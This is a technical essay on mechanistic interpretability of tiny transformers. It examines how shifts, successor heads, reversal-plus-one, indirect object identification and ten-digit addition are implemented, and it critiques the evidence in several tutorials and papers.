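*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* calls adding one modulo 4 "effectively a non-linear transformation" and gives that as the reason its model needs an MLP. The rule is indeed non-linear on ordinary numbers, because it maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2, 3 and 0, and no straight line passes through all four points.

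A transformer, however, doesn't receive the number 3 as a quantity. It receives a token, which is equivalent to a one-hot vector: p entries that are all zero except for a 1 in the token's place. A fixed shift only permutes these places, and a permutation is a matrix. For p = 4 it is

```
P = | 0  0  0  1 |
    | 1  0  0  0 |
    | 0  1  0  0 |
    | 0  0  1  0 |
```

Multiplying the one-hot vector of 3 by P gives the one-hot vector of 0, because the shift wraps around. *Do traveling waves make good positional encodings?* (2025) uses the same kind of matrix to mark positions in a sequence and gives the matrix's eigenvalues as the p roots λ_f above.

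The tutorial supports its claim with XOR, the standard example of a problem that no linear model can solve. But XOR adds two variable bits modulo 2, which is a different problem from adding a constant to one variable. The tutorial's results also include a position where the right token ranks first before the MLP acts.

Whether a linear map can perform the shift inside the residual stream depends on where the tokens lie. Suppose the order round the square is 0, 2, 1, 3, so that 0 has the vector (1, 0) and 1 has (−1, 0). A matrix that sends the vector for 0 to the vector for 1 must also send the vector for 1 back to the vector for 0, but the shift should take 1 to 2. With these tied vectors, the model would need a non-linear step. An MLP may therefore be doing the arithmetic in a particular trained model, but we can't establish that from the task alone.

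### Testing for a shift

The simplest test is a table of source tokens against decoded tokens. For the quarter turn, the scores after the shift are:

| Source | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | **1** |
| 3 | **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

*Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* explains that a head that copies tokens has its largest scores on the main diagonal of its token-to-token table. A shift by one moves that diagonal one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the corner. The same notes describe summarising the table by the share of its eigenvalues that are positive, but this can mislead for shifts. Moving each month to the next is a turn of 30 degrees, which has eigenvalues with a real part of 0.87, so a score based on real parts would count a head that does this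 as a copying head.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) applied the table test to language models. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP, a single head and the unembedding, and checked whether the head scored the next item above every other item in the same sequence. Their test set included numbers, letters, days and months. They found heads that passed for more than half of the tokens in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

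Gould and colleagues found that these heads favour later items over earlier ones, so they do not perform a pure shift, in which a score depends only on how many steps around the circle the output lies ahead of the input. In one Pythia model, they also found directions shared by numbers with the same last digit, and used them to edit a token's value. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the head gave the matching successor in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 percent for months. Edits to a smaller digit worked much less well.

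*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for such heads by attention pattern in three models that all solved most successor tasks. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE put at least 78 percent of their attention on the current token, as the 2023 account predicts, but the top candidate in Pythia 1B put 91 percent on the previous token and only 7 percent on the current one. The table of source and decoded tokens tests what a head does with a token it attends to, which an attention pattern can't show.

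Another test fits the matrix directly. After subtracting the mean, a researcher looks for the S that minimises

Σ ‖S E(k) − E(k + 1)‖²

over some of the tokens, then checks whether S also sends the remaining tokens to their successors. Repeating the fit with shuffled labels shows how well it would do by chance.

Fitting S to the token table only shows which shifts the table permits. A square that can be rotated to add one can also be rotated to add two or three. To find out what the model does, the researcher has to fit S to pairs of residual vectors taken before and after a component acts. When the component reads and writes at the same position, the "after" vector must include the "before" vector, for the reason given above.

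The eigenvalues of the fitted matrix are useful because they don't depend on the basis. A change of basis M turns S into MSM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. For example, stretching the first axis of the square sixfold moves the tokens to (6, 0), (0, 1), (−6, 0) and (0, −1), and the shift becomes

```
S = |  0   −6 |
    | 1/6   0 |
```

This no longer looks like a rotation, and the same stretch changed which token was nearest by cosine in the earlier example. But the eigenvalues are still i and −i, a quarter turn in either direction. Their angle also gives the frequency, which in Paccanaro and Hinton's system is 108.02 degrees divided by 36, or 3.00.

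### When a perfect fit proves little

All of this evidence depends on having many more tokens than dimensions. If d is at least p and the token vectors are linearly independent, a matrix can map each one to any vector. It can add one, swap 0 and 2, or apply any other permutation, even if the vectors don't form a circle. With a learned constant, d = p − 1 is enough if subtracting one token vector from each of the others leaves p − 1 linearly independent vectors.

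Each token contributes d equations to the fit, and S has d² unknown entries. The last column of the table below gives the share of token orders for which some matrix adds one perfectly, assuming the vectors are independent for d = 4 and form a regular polygon for d = 2.

| Tokens and dimensions | Equations | Unknowns | Orders that allow a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 4, d = 4 | 16 | 16 | All |
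| p = 4, d = 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 in 3 |
| p = 17, d = 2 | 34 | 4 | About 1 in 1.3 trillion |

With p = 17 and d = 2, two tokens and their successors are usually enough to determine S, and the other fifteen tokens test it. If S fits all of them, coincidence is very unlikely. With p = 4 and d = 2, if a model's tokens form a square for some unrelated reason, such as keeping them far apart, there is a one in three chance that they are in an order that allows a rotation to add one.

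With p = 4 and d = 4, holding out a token doesn't help, because the other three give 12 equations for 16 unknowns and don't determine where S sends the fourth. If the vectors are perpendicular, the standard least-squares solution sends it to zero, so even a genuine shift would fail the test. The eigenvalues don't help either, since every matrix that moves four independent vectors round in a cycle has the eigenvalues 1, i, −1 and −i, whichever cycle the researcher fits.

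A somewhat more informative measure is how much of the token vectors' spread around their mean lies in the circle. For four perpendicular vectors of equal length, two thirds of the spread lies in the circle and one third in the alternating term. A share well above two thirds would suggest that training favoured the circle, although in a model without normalisation a change of basis alone could alter the share.

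Sutskever and Hinton argued in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* (2008) that high-dimensional vectors can represent almost any small set of relations, so fitting the training examples is weak evidence that they will generalize to new ones. Low-dimensional vectors can fit the examples only by using their regularities. The ratio of tokens to dimensions therefore matters more for reading a tiny transformer than the model's small size.

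### The Caesar cipher puzzle

A Caesar cipher moves every letter of a text the same number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "a bay" into "d edb". *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (Callum McDougall, 2023) collects small trained models for readers to interpret. Its January 2024 puzzle is a transformer that takes enciphered text and outputs the shift. The model has two attention layers with two heads each and no MLP. In the easy version, the text consists of common three-letter words.

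The series ends with this puzzle and does not include a solution. Its successor, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, covers other tasks, such as counting distinct symbols and finding the largest number in a list.

The model has to identify a shift instead of applying one, so its residual vectors need not move from one letter to the next. The classical method, which the online demonstration *Caesar cipher* illustrates, compares the letter frequencies of the coded text with those of English. If letter j occurs nⱼ times and q gives the English frequencies, one can score each possible shift s by

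score(s) = Σ nⱼ log q(j − s),

where j − s wraps round at 26. Attention can do most of this. A head that attends equally to every position writes an average of the letters' value vectors, which can contain the letter frequencies, and the unembedding can then apply the logarithms as fixed weights.

If the model works this way, its table of letters against shifts should be circulant, with each row a shifted copy of the one before. Storan and colleagues tested the month statistics for the same property. They replaced each entry with the average of all entries at the same distance, and these averages explained 87 percent of the variation in the original table. The same check on the puzzle model would show whether it treats all shifts alike. The model might not depend on single letters at all, since whole words in the easy version provide more information and a second attention layer could use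 them.

*Solving Cryptograms by Designing a Transformer* builds a transformer by hand for the same 26 shifts. This can show that some set of weights solves the task, but the puzzle is about the weights learned in training.

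## A worked case in four dimensions: reverse a sequence and add one modulo 4

*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a March 2025 project for an AI safety course, trains a tiny transformer to reverse a sequence of digits and add one to each modulo 4, then investigates which part of the model performs each operation. It is a good example of the method because it includes enough code and numbers for readers to check its conclusion.

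### The task, the model and the author's reading

The model reads a start marker and eight digits, x₀ to x₇, each from 0 to 3. It must then produce eight more, y₀ to y₇, which are the input digits in reverse order with one added to each modulo 4. The input 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 0, 3, 1 should give 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 3, 2, 1.

A transformer predicts the next token at every position, so it predicts each answer token one position before that token appears. The start marker is at position 0 and x₇ is at position 8, so the model predicts y₀ at position 8 and y₇ at position 15. To predict y₀, it needs x₇, the token it has just read.

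The model has one layer with one attention head, d = 4, an MLP with 16 hidden units, LayerNorm, and a vocabulary of five tokens. It has about 365 learned parameters. The author trained it on 60,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs and reports 100 percent accuracy on the other 5,536.

The author designed the task so that attention would reverse the sequence and the MLP would add one, and concluded that the trained model "neatly divides the task" this way. The evidence is an attention table, the token probabilities before and after the MLP, and two ablations, in which the author disabled one part of the model at a time and remeasured the accuracy.

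Two papers make this a reasonable expectation. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a hand-built transformer that reverses words with one attention head and no MLP. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) trained models to apply a chain of one-to-one functions, a class that includes adding one modulo 4. When the residual stream was decoded with the model's own unembedding, accuracy jumped after MLPs and rarely rose after attention. But these are different models, and the numbers from the reverse-and-add-one model fit the expectation much less well.

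### Which inputs the model was tested on

The author writes that the code shuffles the inputs before splitting them, but the printed code has no shuffle. The first held-out input is 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0. Read as a base-4 number, this is 60,000, the first input an unshuffled split would hold out, while a shuffle would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of putting it there.

The held-out inputs are the last 5,536 in counting order. All of them start with 3, so y₇ is always 0. The test is harder than a random one in one respect, since 4,096 of these inputs start with 3, 3, and no training input does. Getting them all right is good evidence that the model didn't just memorise whole sequences, but it doesn't test y₇ when the first digit is 0, 1 or 2. Running all 65,536 inputs would have settled this.

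The lack of shuffling also affects the inspection, because the code looks inside the model using the first four held-out inputs, which differ only in their last digit.

### The attention table

The author prints the attention weights for one input and points to a diagonal, where each answer draws on the matching input digit. The table below gives the weight on the digit that each answer needs. The printed rows cover only the eight input digits, so the last column gives the rest of the weight, which must fall on the start marker or on answers already given.

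| Answer | Digit needed | Value of that digit | Attention to it | Attention outside the input digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | x₇ | varies | 95.3% | about 0% |
| y₁ | x₆ | 0 | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| y₂ | x₅ | 2 | 63.3% | 12.0% |
| y₃ | x₄ | 1 | 90.4% | about 0% |
| y₄ | x₃ | 2 | **0.2%** | 99.8% |
| y₅ | x₂ | 2 | **6.5%** | 85.1% |
| y₆ | x₁ | 2 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| y₇ | x₀ | 3 | 89.7% | 4.9% |

Five rows fit the author's description well, y₂ fits it loosely, and y₄ and y₅ don't fit. The author labels the row for y₄ as attending to x₃. That is the largest entry in the printed part of the row, but it is 0.2 percent. For y₅, the model attends slightly more to x₃ than to the digit it needs.

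The model still gets these answers right, even though the start marker and the earlier answers carry no information about x₃. Only the attention head moves information between positions, so it must carry the digit to position 12, where the model predicts y₄. The value vector may be large enough to matter even at a weight of 0.2 percent. Alternatively, the weight itself may carry the information. If a 0, 1 or 3 at x₃ would attract strong attention and a 2 does not, then the absence of attention is enough to identify the 2.

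The table slightly supports the second idea, because the three rows with the least attention on the right digit all need a 2. However, y₆ also needs a 2 and has 90.4 percent of its attention on the right digit, so the model can't be applying one rule at every position. Eight rows from one input are not enough to tell whether the idea is right. The author could have tested it by changing x₃ and printing the row again.

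Even a perfect diagonal would show only which positions the head attends to. The head could still be adding one to each token as it copies it, like the successor heads that Gould and colleagues found in language models.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* shows how misleading an attention pattern can be. A language model reads a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and it has to name the recipient. In Pythia 1B, some heads attend strongly to the recipient's name, but removing the top five raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

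### Before and after the MLP

For the first held-out input, the author decodes the residual vector before and after the MLP and prints the results at four of the eight positions.

| Position | Digit to copy | Right answer | Top token before MLP | Digit to copy, before | Right answer, before | Right answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.615 |
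| 13 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.943 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.855 | 0.953 |

After the MLP, the right answer leads at all eight positions. The model has only one layer, so the vector after the MLP is the final vector, and in a model with 100 percent accuracy the right answer has to lead there, whichever part of the model produced it. This column therefore mostly repeats the accuracy figure, though the author takes it as clear evidence that the MLP adds one.

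In the vector before the MLP, the copied digit is not the most likely token at any of the four positions, and at position 8 it is the least likely of all five tokens. If attention had copied the digit and left the MLP to add 1, we might expect the copied digit to be the most likely token in this vector.

At position 8, the right answer already has a probability of 0.996 before the MLP. x₇ is already at this position, so the model doesn't need to move it there. The embedding of x₇, the head, or the two together have evidently produced a vector that the unembedding maps to x₇ + 1. At position 15, the right answer, token 0, also ranks first before the MLP, but this is weaker evidence because token 0 ranks first at positions 11 and 13 too, where it is wrong. It may be a default that happens to be right at position 15.

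A note in the tutorial explains that the vector before the MLP is hard to read because it mixes the position's own embedding with value vectors from several places, so it need not decode as the attended digit. That is correct, so the mismatch should not count as a refutation of the claim that attention delivers a clean copy, but the printout does not support that claim either.

The same printout holds some information about the MLP's own contribution. Softmax turns sums of logits into products, so dividing each token's probability after the MLP by its probability before shows which tokens the MLP's output favours. The author did not do this calculation. It gives:

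| Position | Right answer | Factor for 0 | Factor for 1 | Factor for 2 | Factor for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | **3.0** | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.013 | **8.2** | 7.3 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.20 | **25.7** |
| 15 | 0 | 1.1 | **6.3** | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The MLP's output favours the right answer at positions 11 and 13. At position 8 it favours 0 over the right answer, 1, and at position 15 it favours 1 over the right answer, 0. In both cases the running total already favoured the right answer by enough that it still does after the MLP's output is added.

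The MLP could still be adding one. An MLP that gives a copied digit's vector a quarter turn would favour the next two digits equally, as the head did in the earlier example. At position 11 the MLP favours 2 and 3 almost equally, as this turn would for a copied 1. At position 15 it raises 0 and 1, as the turn would for a copied 3, though by very different factors. Positions 8 and 13 don't match. Two matches among four positions of one input are not enough to tell whether the MLP adds one.

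### The missing normalisation

A further problem with all these probabilities is that the model never computes them. The tutorial uses TransformerLens, a library for recording a transformer's internal vectors. TransformerLens' source listing, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), shows that a model built with LayerNorm normalises the last residual vector before applying the unembedding. The tutorial's code skips this step and multiplies the raw vector by the unembedding matrix. It also leaves out the learned constant for each token, which TransformerLens' documentation page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists separately from the matrix.

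LayerNorm removes one of the four dimensions, so the printed probabilities may partly reflect a component the model discards. Its learned gains and shifts can also reorder the tokens. TransformerLens merges these gains and shifts into the neighbouring weights by default when it loads a pretrained model, but the author built this model from scratch with the setting that keeps them separate.

Including the omitted normalisation might put the digit to be copied in the lead before the MLP after all, or it might shrink the 0.996 at position 8. The correction takes one extra line of code, and any conclusion drawn from the vectors before the MLP should wait for it.

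### The ablations

When the author set the MLP's output weights to zero, accuracy on the held-out inputs fell from 100 to 17.67 percent. Zeroing the attention head's output weights instead reduced it to 29.19 percent. Random guessing among four digits would average 25 percent. By these figures, removing the MLP did more damage, although the author calls the attention ablation more severe.

In any case, 25 percent is a poor yardstick for this held-out set, because its answers are lopsided. Counting the right answers in all 5,536 sequences shows what a model would score by giving the same digit every time:

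| Constant answer | Accuracy on the held-out set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 17.67% |
| 3 | 22.3% |

A broken model can therefore score from about 18 to 42 percent depending on which digit it always outputs, so the difference between 17.67 and 29.19 percent is weak evidence of which part matters more. The author suspected that the two figures would have been closer on the whole set of inputs, where every constant answer would score exactly 25 percent and the comparison would be fairer.

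Without the MLP, the model's score matches the score for always answering 2 to two decimal places. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the model without its MLP gives the same answer to every input. A model that copied the right digit but failed to add one would have an accuracy of zero, because it would output 0 where the answer is 1, 1 where it is 2, and so on.

If the ablated model does always answer 2, it behaves differently from the "before MLP" printout, where 1 and 0 lead, but the two are computed differently. Zeroing the MLP's output weights leaves in place a learned constant that the MLP adds to every vector, and the ablated model still normalises its final vector, while the printout omits both the constant and the normalisation. The other ablation likewise leaves the attention head's learned constant in place.

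The 29.19 percent is not a clean measure of what the model can do without transport either. A model with no attention can still work out y₀, because x₇ is already at the position where it predicts y₀, and it can get y₇ right on every held-out input by always answering 0 at position 15. Those two answers alone would give it 25 percent accuracy.

The ablations show that this trained model needs the output of both attention and the MLP. Attention had to be necessary, because without it the model has no access to seven of the eight digits. The need for the MLP is more informative, but it could have many explanations. The MLP might add one, but it might instead clean up the mixture that the head leaves behind, cancel the embedding of the token already at the position, or turn the strange attention pattern for y₄ into a digit.

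*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues generally against reading a model's parts in isolation. It shows that transformers can solve a well-understood bracket-matching task with very different attention patterns and with no visible trace of the task in individual components. The proofs establish that such solutions exist, but not how often training finds them. The rows for y₄ and y₅ suggest that training can produce an untidy solution even in a model with 365 parameters.

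### Measurements that would decide

The claim that the MLP adds one is hard to test. A fitted map can't show this, because the map could add one itself. Whether a vector represents k or k + 1 also depends on whether one compares it with the token vectors in the embedding or those in the unembedding, which TransformerLens creates as separate components.

Suppose a model of this kind solves plain reversal whatever tokens are in the answer positions. If we relabel its output table so that the vector that scored 0 now scores 1, the vector that scored 1 now scores 2, and so on modulo 4, the model reverses and adds one with the same attention head and MLP. If the original model needed the MLP to be accurate at plain reversal in four dimensions, the new model needs it too, and ablating it would sharply reduce accuracy even though the MLP does no adding.

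This suggests training the same architecture on plain reversal and ablating the MLP there as a control. The author expects attention alone to handle reversal, so accuracy should hardly fall. A companion experiment is to train on the full task without an MLP. The head or the unembedding could in principle supply the shift, so success would show that the task doesn't require an MLP. Both experiments need several random starts, since one run may find a solution that others don't.

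For the model already trained, the first step is to repeat the before-and-after comparison properly, applying the final normalisation and the learned constants and running all 65,536 inputs. At each of the eight positions, the comparison should count how often the leading token before the MLP is k, k + 1 or something else. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* similarly averages its readings over many combinations of functions, while the tutorial prints four positions of one input.

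The second is the head's own table of source tokens against output tokens. Elhage and colleagues obtain it by multiplying four matrices:

W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The largest entries would show whether the head copies digits or has already added one. In this model, LayerNorm acts on the token and position embeddings together before they reach the head, so the table should be computed separately for each of the eight input positions. The table would cover only the head's direct contribution to the logits, not what reaches them through the MLP. The same calculation without the head, W_U W_E, would show whether the embedding of x₇ already favors x₇ + 1 at position 8.

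The puzzle of y₄ needs a different test. Elhage and colleagues describe a suitable one, in which they run a model once to collect its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. Here, one would freeze the weights from an input where x₃ is 2, change x₃ to 0, and see whether the model's answer changes from 3 to 1. If it does, the value vector carries the digit despite the tiny attention weight. If the answer changes to 1 only when the weights are recomputed, the attention pattern carries the digit, and "attention fetches, the MLP adds" would be the wrong description for that position.

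## Small models read from input to output

Nobody has yet established which part of the reverse-and-add-one model does the adding. For three other tiny models, researchers have published accounts that run from the input tokens to the predicted token. The most detailed is for a model with only two numbers per token.

### The plus-last-even model

Mahajne and Moldwin trained their model on sequences made of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus sign, the next token must be the most recent even number, so 5, 3, 8, 7, + continues with 8. Everywhere else, any token may follow, and they drew a plus sign with probability 0.3 and each of the eleven numbers with probability about 0.064.

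The model takes up to eight tokens at a time. It has one attention head, whose weighted sum of value vectors goes directly into the residual stream, and an MLP with 32 hidden units. The published formulas include no normalisation. Counting the entries of all the matrices gives about 250 parameters, about 160 of them in the MLP.

During training, the share of wrong answers after a plus sign fell from about 90 percent to nearly zero. It hardly changed for the first 7,500 of 20,000 steps, while the model learned how often each token occurs and moved the plus sign's vector away from the vectors for the numbers.

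In the trained token table, the six even numbers are far apart at the top of the plane. The five odd numbers are clustered in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both groups. The clustering makes sense because no answer depends on which odd number the sequence contains.

The eight position vectors are stacked vertically, from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top. The gaps between them are small compared with the distances between the groups of tokens. Adding each position vector to each token embedding gives 96 points, and each token appears as a short vertical column of eight.

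**Queries and keys.** When the model reaches a plus sign, the head has to find the latest even number. If q is the query of the plus sign, and a token with vector x stands at a position with vector p, the attention score is

```
score = (q · W_K x  +  q · W_K p) / √2
```

where W_K is the key matrix. The token and the position contribute separately. For the latest even number to win every time, the gap between even and odd numbers must exceed the height of the whole ladder, or a recent odd number could beat an early even one. A single rung must also exceed the differences between the even numbers, or a high-scoring 8 could beat a more recent 2.

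But the even numbers can't all have the same vector, since the model has to output the right one. Two dimensions are just enough, because the query measures one direction and the even numbers can spread out along the other. Mahajne and Moldwin do not state this explanation explicitly, but the learned layout fits it. Even numbers lie above odd ones, plus signs lie below both, and later positions lie above earlier ones, so a query that roughly measured height would rank the tokens correctly.

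Their evidence is a plot of all 96 queries and 96 keys in one plane. The queries of the plus sign form a tight line. The keys of even numbers lie nearest to it, with later positions nearer than earlier ones, and the keys of odd numbers lie far away. A table of the dot products shows the same pattern. Each dot product depends only on one query and one key, so 96 × 96 = 9,216 numbers contain every attention score the model can compute.

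The MLP processes each position separately, so the prediction at a position depends only on z, the residual vector after the head has added its output. Since z has two entries, Mahajne and Moldwin could map the predicted tokens by running points from all over the plane through the rest of the model and colouring each point by the most probable token.

They call the upper half of the resulting map the indifference region. In this region, the plus sign has the highest probability and no number stands out, which is the best prediction when anything may follow. The lower half contains a separate zone for each even number, where the model gives that number nearly all the probability.

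Mahajne and Moldwin then plotted the 96 embeddings on the map. Most of the numbers fall in the indifference region, while all eight versions of the plus sign fall in the lower half. A plus sign's embedding therefore already puts the vector where the model predicts some even number, and the head has to push it towards the correct one.

The value vectors provide that push. On the same map, they lie in the same order as the zones of the even numbers. Their exact positions are less informative, because the model adds the embedding of the plus sign to each value vector before the MLP. This shifts all the value vectors by the same amount, which preserves their order but can move each into a different zone.

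In the input `4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +`, the final plus sign is at position 7. The even numbers before it are the 4s at positions 0 and 3 and the 6 at position 4. The 9 and the 5 are more recent, but they are odd and their keys score low. The head puts most of its weight on the 6, so its output is almost a copy of the value vector of a 6 at position 4. Adding this output to the embedding of the plus sign gives a z in the zone of 6, so the model predicts 6.

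The plus sign at position 2 can attend only to the 4, the 1 and itself. Its vector lands in the zone of 4, which is the actual next token. At the positions that hold numbers, the head's output leaves the vector in the indifference region, where a plus sign is the most likely next token.

In this example 6 is also the largest even number so far, so a model that always picked the largest would give the same answer. The trace can't rule out such a model, though the low error rate on new sequences does. A plus sign can stand at positions 1 to 7, and the latest even number can be any of six at any earlier position, which makes 168 combinations, of which the trace follows two. Each combination has one ideal landing point, which is the plus sign's embedding added to the even number's value vector. Plotting all 168 points on the map would show whether each falls in the right zone.

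### Why the map says more than the nearest token

Comparing the last z in this example with the token table instead would probably give the plus sign as the nearest token, even though the model is about to predict 6. The vector lies in the lower half of the plane, where the plus signs are, while the embedding of 6 lies in the upper half.

This model has separate input and output embeddings and an MLP before its output layer, so the input embedding of a 6 needn't be near the place from which the model predicts a 6. The logit lens would use the right output table but skip the MLP. The map runs each point through the rest of the model, including the MLP.

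The map also survives the kind of stretch that can change the nearest token, because the zones stretch together with the points.

However, the map doesn't show what the MLP does separately, because it treats the MLP, the second addition and the unembedding as a single function from z to a prediction. Mahajne and Moldwin are careful to claim only "near-complete interpretability of the attention and embedding pathway", which excludes the MLP and so nearly two thirds of the parameters. The MLP may be doing little here, since a linear output layer can also divide a plane into seven regions. Training the model without the MLP would help to settle this.

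Mahajne and Moldwin list other limits. They analysed one model from one random seed, with one layer and one head, and they doubt that two dimensions would be enough for more complex rules. Layouts could differ from run to run, although *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that three one-layer models with different seeds shared a three-dimensional core on another small task. The map would also be less simple for a deeper model, because after an early layer the prediction at one position also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, so no single plane shows it.

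### Two heads that track names

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a symbolic version of the task in which a language model has to name the recipient of a gift. The model reads a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker. It must output the name that occurred only once. For example, after John, Mary, John, the answer is Mary.

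Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and each pair has two ways to repeat a name, which makes 60 sequences. Adhikari trained on all 60 in every batch. The models have eight tokens and d = 8, with no MLP or normalisation.

A model without attention gives each name a probability of one in six. A model with one attention head gives about half to each of the two names in the sequence, so it doesn't identify the correct one. A model with two heads, each half the size, has the same number of parameters as the one-head model and solves all 60 sequences.

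Without an MLP, the final vector is the sum of the end marker's embedding, its position embedding and the outputs of the two heads. Only the heads' outputs depend on the names. Adhikari projected each term onto the correct name's vector, the other name's vector, their sum and their difference.

The output of one head lies closest to the sum, and the output of the other lies closest to the difference. They can be called the copying head and the contrast head. In idealised form, their outputs add up to

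```
(correct + other) + (correct − other) = 2 × correct
```

so the wrong name cancels and the right one doubles.

Adhikari warns that the reading isn't clean, because the contrast head's output also has components along the correct name and along the sum. If the two name vectors have the same length, a pure difference also points partly towards the correct name, so that overlap is expected. But a pure difference would have no component along the sum, so the overlap with the sum is a real departure from the ideal.

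Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged embedding to see which behaviour depends on position alone. The copying head still attended to the positions of the first two names. The contrast head attended mainly to the third name, which is always the repeated one. This suggests a simple algorithm in which the copying head adds the first two names and the contrast head subtracts the third.

Adhikari also reports that, with the real names restored, the contrast head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated, as if it detected which name is unique. In a one-layer model, this pattern can hold on average, but not within a single pair of names.

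The answer always comes from the end marker, so the query is the same for all 60 sequences. The scores of the first two names depend only on those names and their positions, and no earlier layer has compared them with the third. The ratio between their attention weights therefore can't change when the third name does.

An invented example shows how an average can suggest otherwise. Suppose that before the weights are scaled to add up to one, John counts nine times as much as Mary, and the third position counts twice as much as the others. Leaving out the markers, the weights are:

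| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| Mary, John, John | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| **Average, second name repeated** | **39%** | **20%** | **40%** |
| John, Mary, John | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Mary, John, Mary | 8% | 75% | 17% |
| **Average, first name repeated** | **20%** | **39%** | **40%** |

On average, this head attends twice as much to the name that isn't repeated. But in every sequence, it gives John nine times as much weight as Mary in the first two positions. The amount of weight the third position takes from both varies between sequences. An explanation of the trained head has to include this competition, and printing the weights for individual sequences would show how it works.

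Adhikari's eigenvalue analysis only partly supports the division of labour between the heads. The copying head's token-to-token table has positive eigenvalues, as expected for a head that copies. For the contrast head's table, half the eigenvalues are positive and half are complex with negative real parts, which is consistent with a mixture of copying and subtracting. The eigenvalues of the query-key tables are harder to use because those tables cover queries from all eight tokens, while only the end marker's query affects the answer.

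Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, so the later head can use the earlier head's output. Removing that output from the later head's queries eliminated nearly all of the accuracy. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93 percentage points, and removing it from the keys lowered it by about 27. In the abstract, Adhikari attributes the exchange between the heads mainly to "query-key interactions", but by these figures the values matter far more than the keys.

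### Ten-digit addition on an arc

In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and the AI model Claude (2026) describe a series of transformers that learn to add two ten-digit numbers. They built the transformers for AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos runs to find the smallest transformer for this task. A version with 67 trained parameters solves all 10,010 test sums, and so does a later one with 57. Zarechnev, writing as evindor in the code repository, calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

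The residual stream has five entries. Two hold the digit and three hold the position. The attention scores depend only on the position entries. The designer assigned these roles, so the individual axes have a meaning in this model.

The designer also fixed the shape of the token table. Instead of learning ten separate vectors, the model computes the vector of digit k as

```
E(k) = ( A cos(α + kδ),  A sin(α + kδ) )
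```

and training sets only the radius A, the starting angle α and the step δ. The digits therefore lie on an arc whatever happens in training. In the 57-parameter model the radius is 11.07 and the arc covers 69.3 degrees, or 7.7 degrees per digit.

**Averaging two digits.** The page for the 67-parameter model, *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, explains the use of the arc. The head attends about equally to the two digits in a column, which averages their vectors, and the height of the average in the plane encodes the sum of the digits. Trigonometry gives a more exact version:

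```
½ [E(x) + E(y)] = A cos(δ(x − y)/2) · (cos θ, sin θ),   θ = α + δ(x + y)/2
```

The angle θ depends only on x + y. The difference x − y reduces the average's length by at most 18 percent on a 69.3-degree arc. So 4 + 5 and 0 + 9 give averages in the same direction, though at slightly different heights unless that direction is horizontal.

The formula also shows why a short arc suits the task better than a full circle. On a full circle, 0 and 5 would lie opposite each other, so their average would be zero and have no direction. On the arc, neighbouring digits are only 7.7 degrees apart, while 0 and 9 are 69.3 degrees apart. A full circle would put 36 degrees between neighbours. This rules out Zarechnev and Claude's explanation that the arc keeps all pairs of digits roughly equally far apart and is nearly ideal for telling ten digits apart.

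An MLP with two hidden units then detects the carry, which occurs when the sum reaches 10. With one hidden unit, the model got only 60 percent of the digits right. The geometry makes the carry easy to detect. For example, if the arc were centred on the horizontal axis, the average would lie above that axis exactly when x + y exceeds 9.

But the input digits in one column don't always determine whether it produces a carry. In 95 + 7, the tens column has only a 9, but it produces a carry because the units add up to 12. Zarechnev and Claude argue that a single layer can't pass carries along through its own earlier answers, and so must look ahead at the input digits. However, the model writes its answer from the last digit to the first, so the earlier answers are already there. If a column has digits x and y and the model has written z below them, then x + y − z is 9 or 10 when the column produced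 a carry and 0 or −1 when it did not, so these three digits are enough to determine whether a carry arrives in the next column.

Later in the write-up, Zarechnev and Claude say that the 57-parameter model uses a mechanism of this kind, and that it is qualitatively different from the one in the larger, 67-parameter model. The two models also normalise differently: the 67-parameter model amplifies one of the digit entries most, while the 57-parameter model amplifies the entry that increases steadily with position. Because of these differences, an explanation of one model can't simply be applied to the other.

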